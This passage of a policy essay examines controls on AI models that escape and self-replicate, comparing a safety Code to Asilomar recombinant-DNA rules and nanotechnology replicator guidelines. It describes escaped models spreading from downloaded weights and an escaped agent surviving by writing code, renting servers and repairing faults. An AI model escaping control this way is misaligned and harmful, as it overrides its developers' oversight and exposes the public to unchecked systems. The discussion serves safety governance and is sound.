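Reports due within five days may come too late to stop an escape. A population that doubled daily would be 32 times larger by the deadline, and the five days don't begin until the company notices the escape. The reports will probably help more in preventing the next escape, because the company has to explain the chain of events and the root cause. Regulators could compare reports from several companies and find a weakness they share.

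Models that anyone can download are the biggest gap here too. If a model spreads from the computer of someone who downloaded it, no secure storage is involved, and that person hasn't signed the Code. If they told the model to spread, they would be unlikely to report it.

### Recombinant DNA

Biologists faced a similar problem in the early 1970s, when they learned to put DNA from one organism into another. Bacteria reproduce on their own, and some scientists feared that one carrying genes from a cancer-causing virus could escape from a laboratory and multiply in people. In July 1974 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments. About 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter safeguards for riskier experiments.

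One safeguard was to use bacteria that could hardly survive outside the laboratory. The microbiologist Roy Curtiss developed a strain that needed a nutrient it couldn't make and was unlikely to find in the human gut. A comparable AI model would have encrypted weights that run only on chips holding the key. The Code calls for a similar measure where appropriate, though the protection would end as soon as someone published the unencrypted weights.

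Scientists largely complied, and had several reasons to. The experiments needed trained people and a proper laboratory. In the United States, most of the money came from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which could take away a laboratory's grants. The NIH turned the Asilomar recommendations into formal guidelines in 1976. The pause had lasted only about seven months, and hardly anyone was selling a product yet. The NIH relaxed the rules as evidence built up that the work was safer than many had feared, so the strictest limits didn't last long.

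Compliance became harder once researchers were racing to make something valuable. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, trying to clone the rat insulin gene, used a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that carries genes into bacteria) before the NIH had certified it. The researchers destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved plasmid. Private companies had more freedom, because the guidelines were compulsory only for institutions that took NIH money.

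AI companies are much like those private companies. They spend their own money, already have products to sell, and could lose customers to a rival during a seven-month pause. No single funder can make them comply. The few companies that make advanced chips and chip-making machines might come closest to that power, since AI developers need their products as badly as the biologists needed grants. But they couldn't do much about a model that runs on a television box.

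### Nanomachines that nobody could build

The engineer Eric Drexler warned in *Engines of Creation* (1986) that microscopic machines might one day build copies of themselves from ordinary materials and outcompete living things. This possibility became known as "grey goo".

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that Drexler co-founded, published guidelines for such machines around 2000. Their central rule was that artificial replicators must not be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Developers could prevent this by making the machines depend on an artificial fuel or on instructions that people broadcast to them. The guidelines also discouraged designs that could evolve and called for error-free copying.

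Nobody is known to have broken the central rule, but nobody has been able to build such a machine either, so the guidelines have never really been tested. They were easy to accept because they ruled out almost nothing a manufacturer would want. In 2004 Drexler and the nanotechnology researcher Chris Phoenix argued that a small factory fixed in one place would be simpler and more efficient than machines that could operate in the wild.

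AI companies likewise have no commercial use for a model that runs on strangers' internet-connected appliances. But they would find it harder than nanotechnology companies to leave out the abilities needed to survive. A nanotechnology company could omit the parts a machine needs to survive outdoors without losing customers. An AI agent that escaped onto the internet would survive by writing code, renting servers and repairing faults, and customers pay for agents that can do these things.
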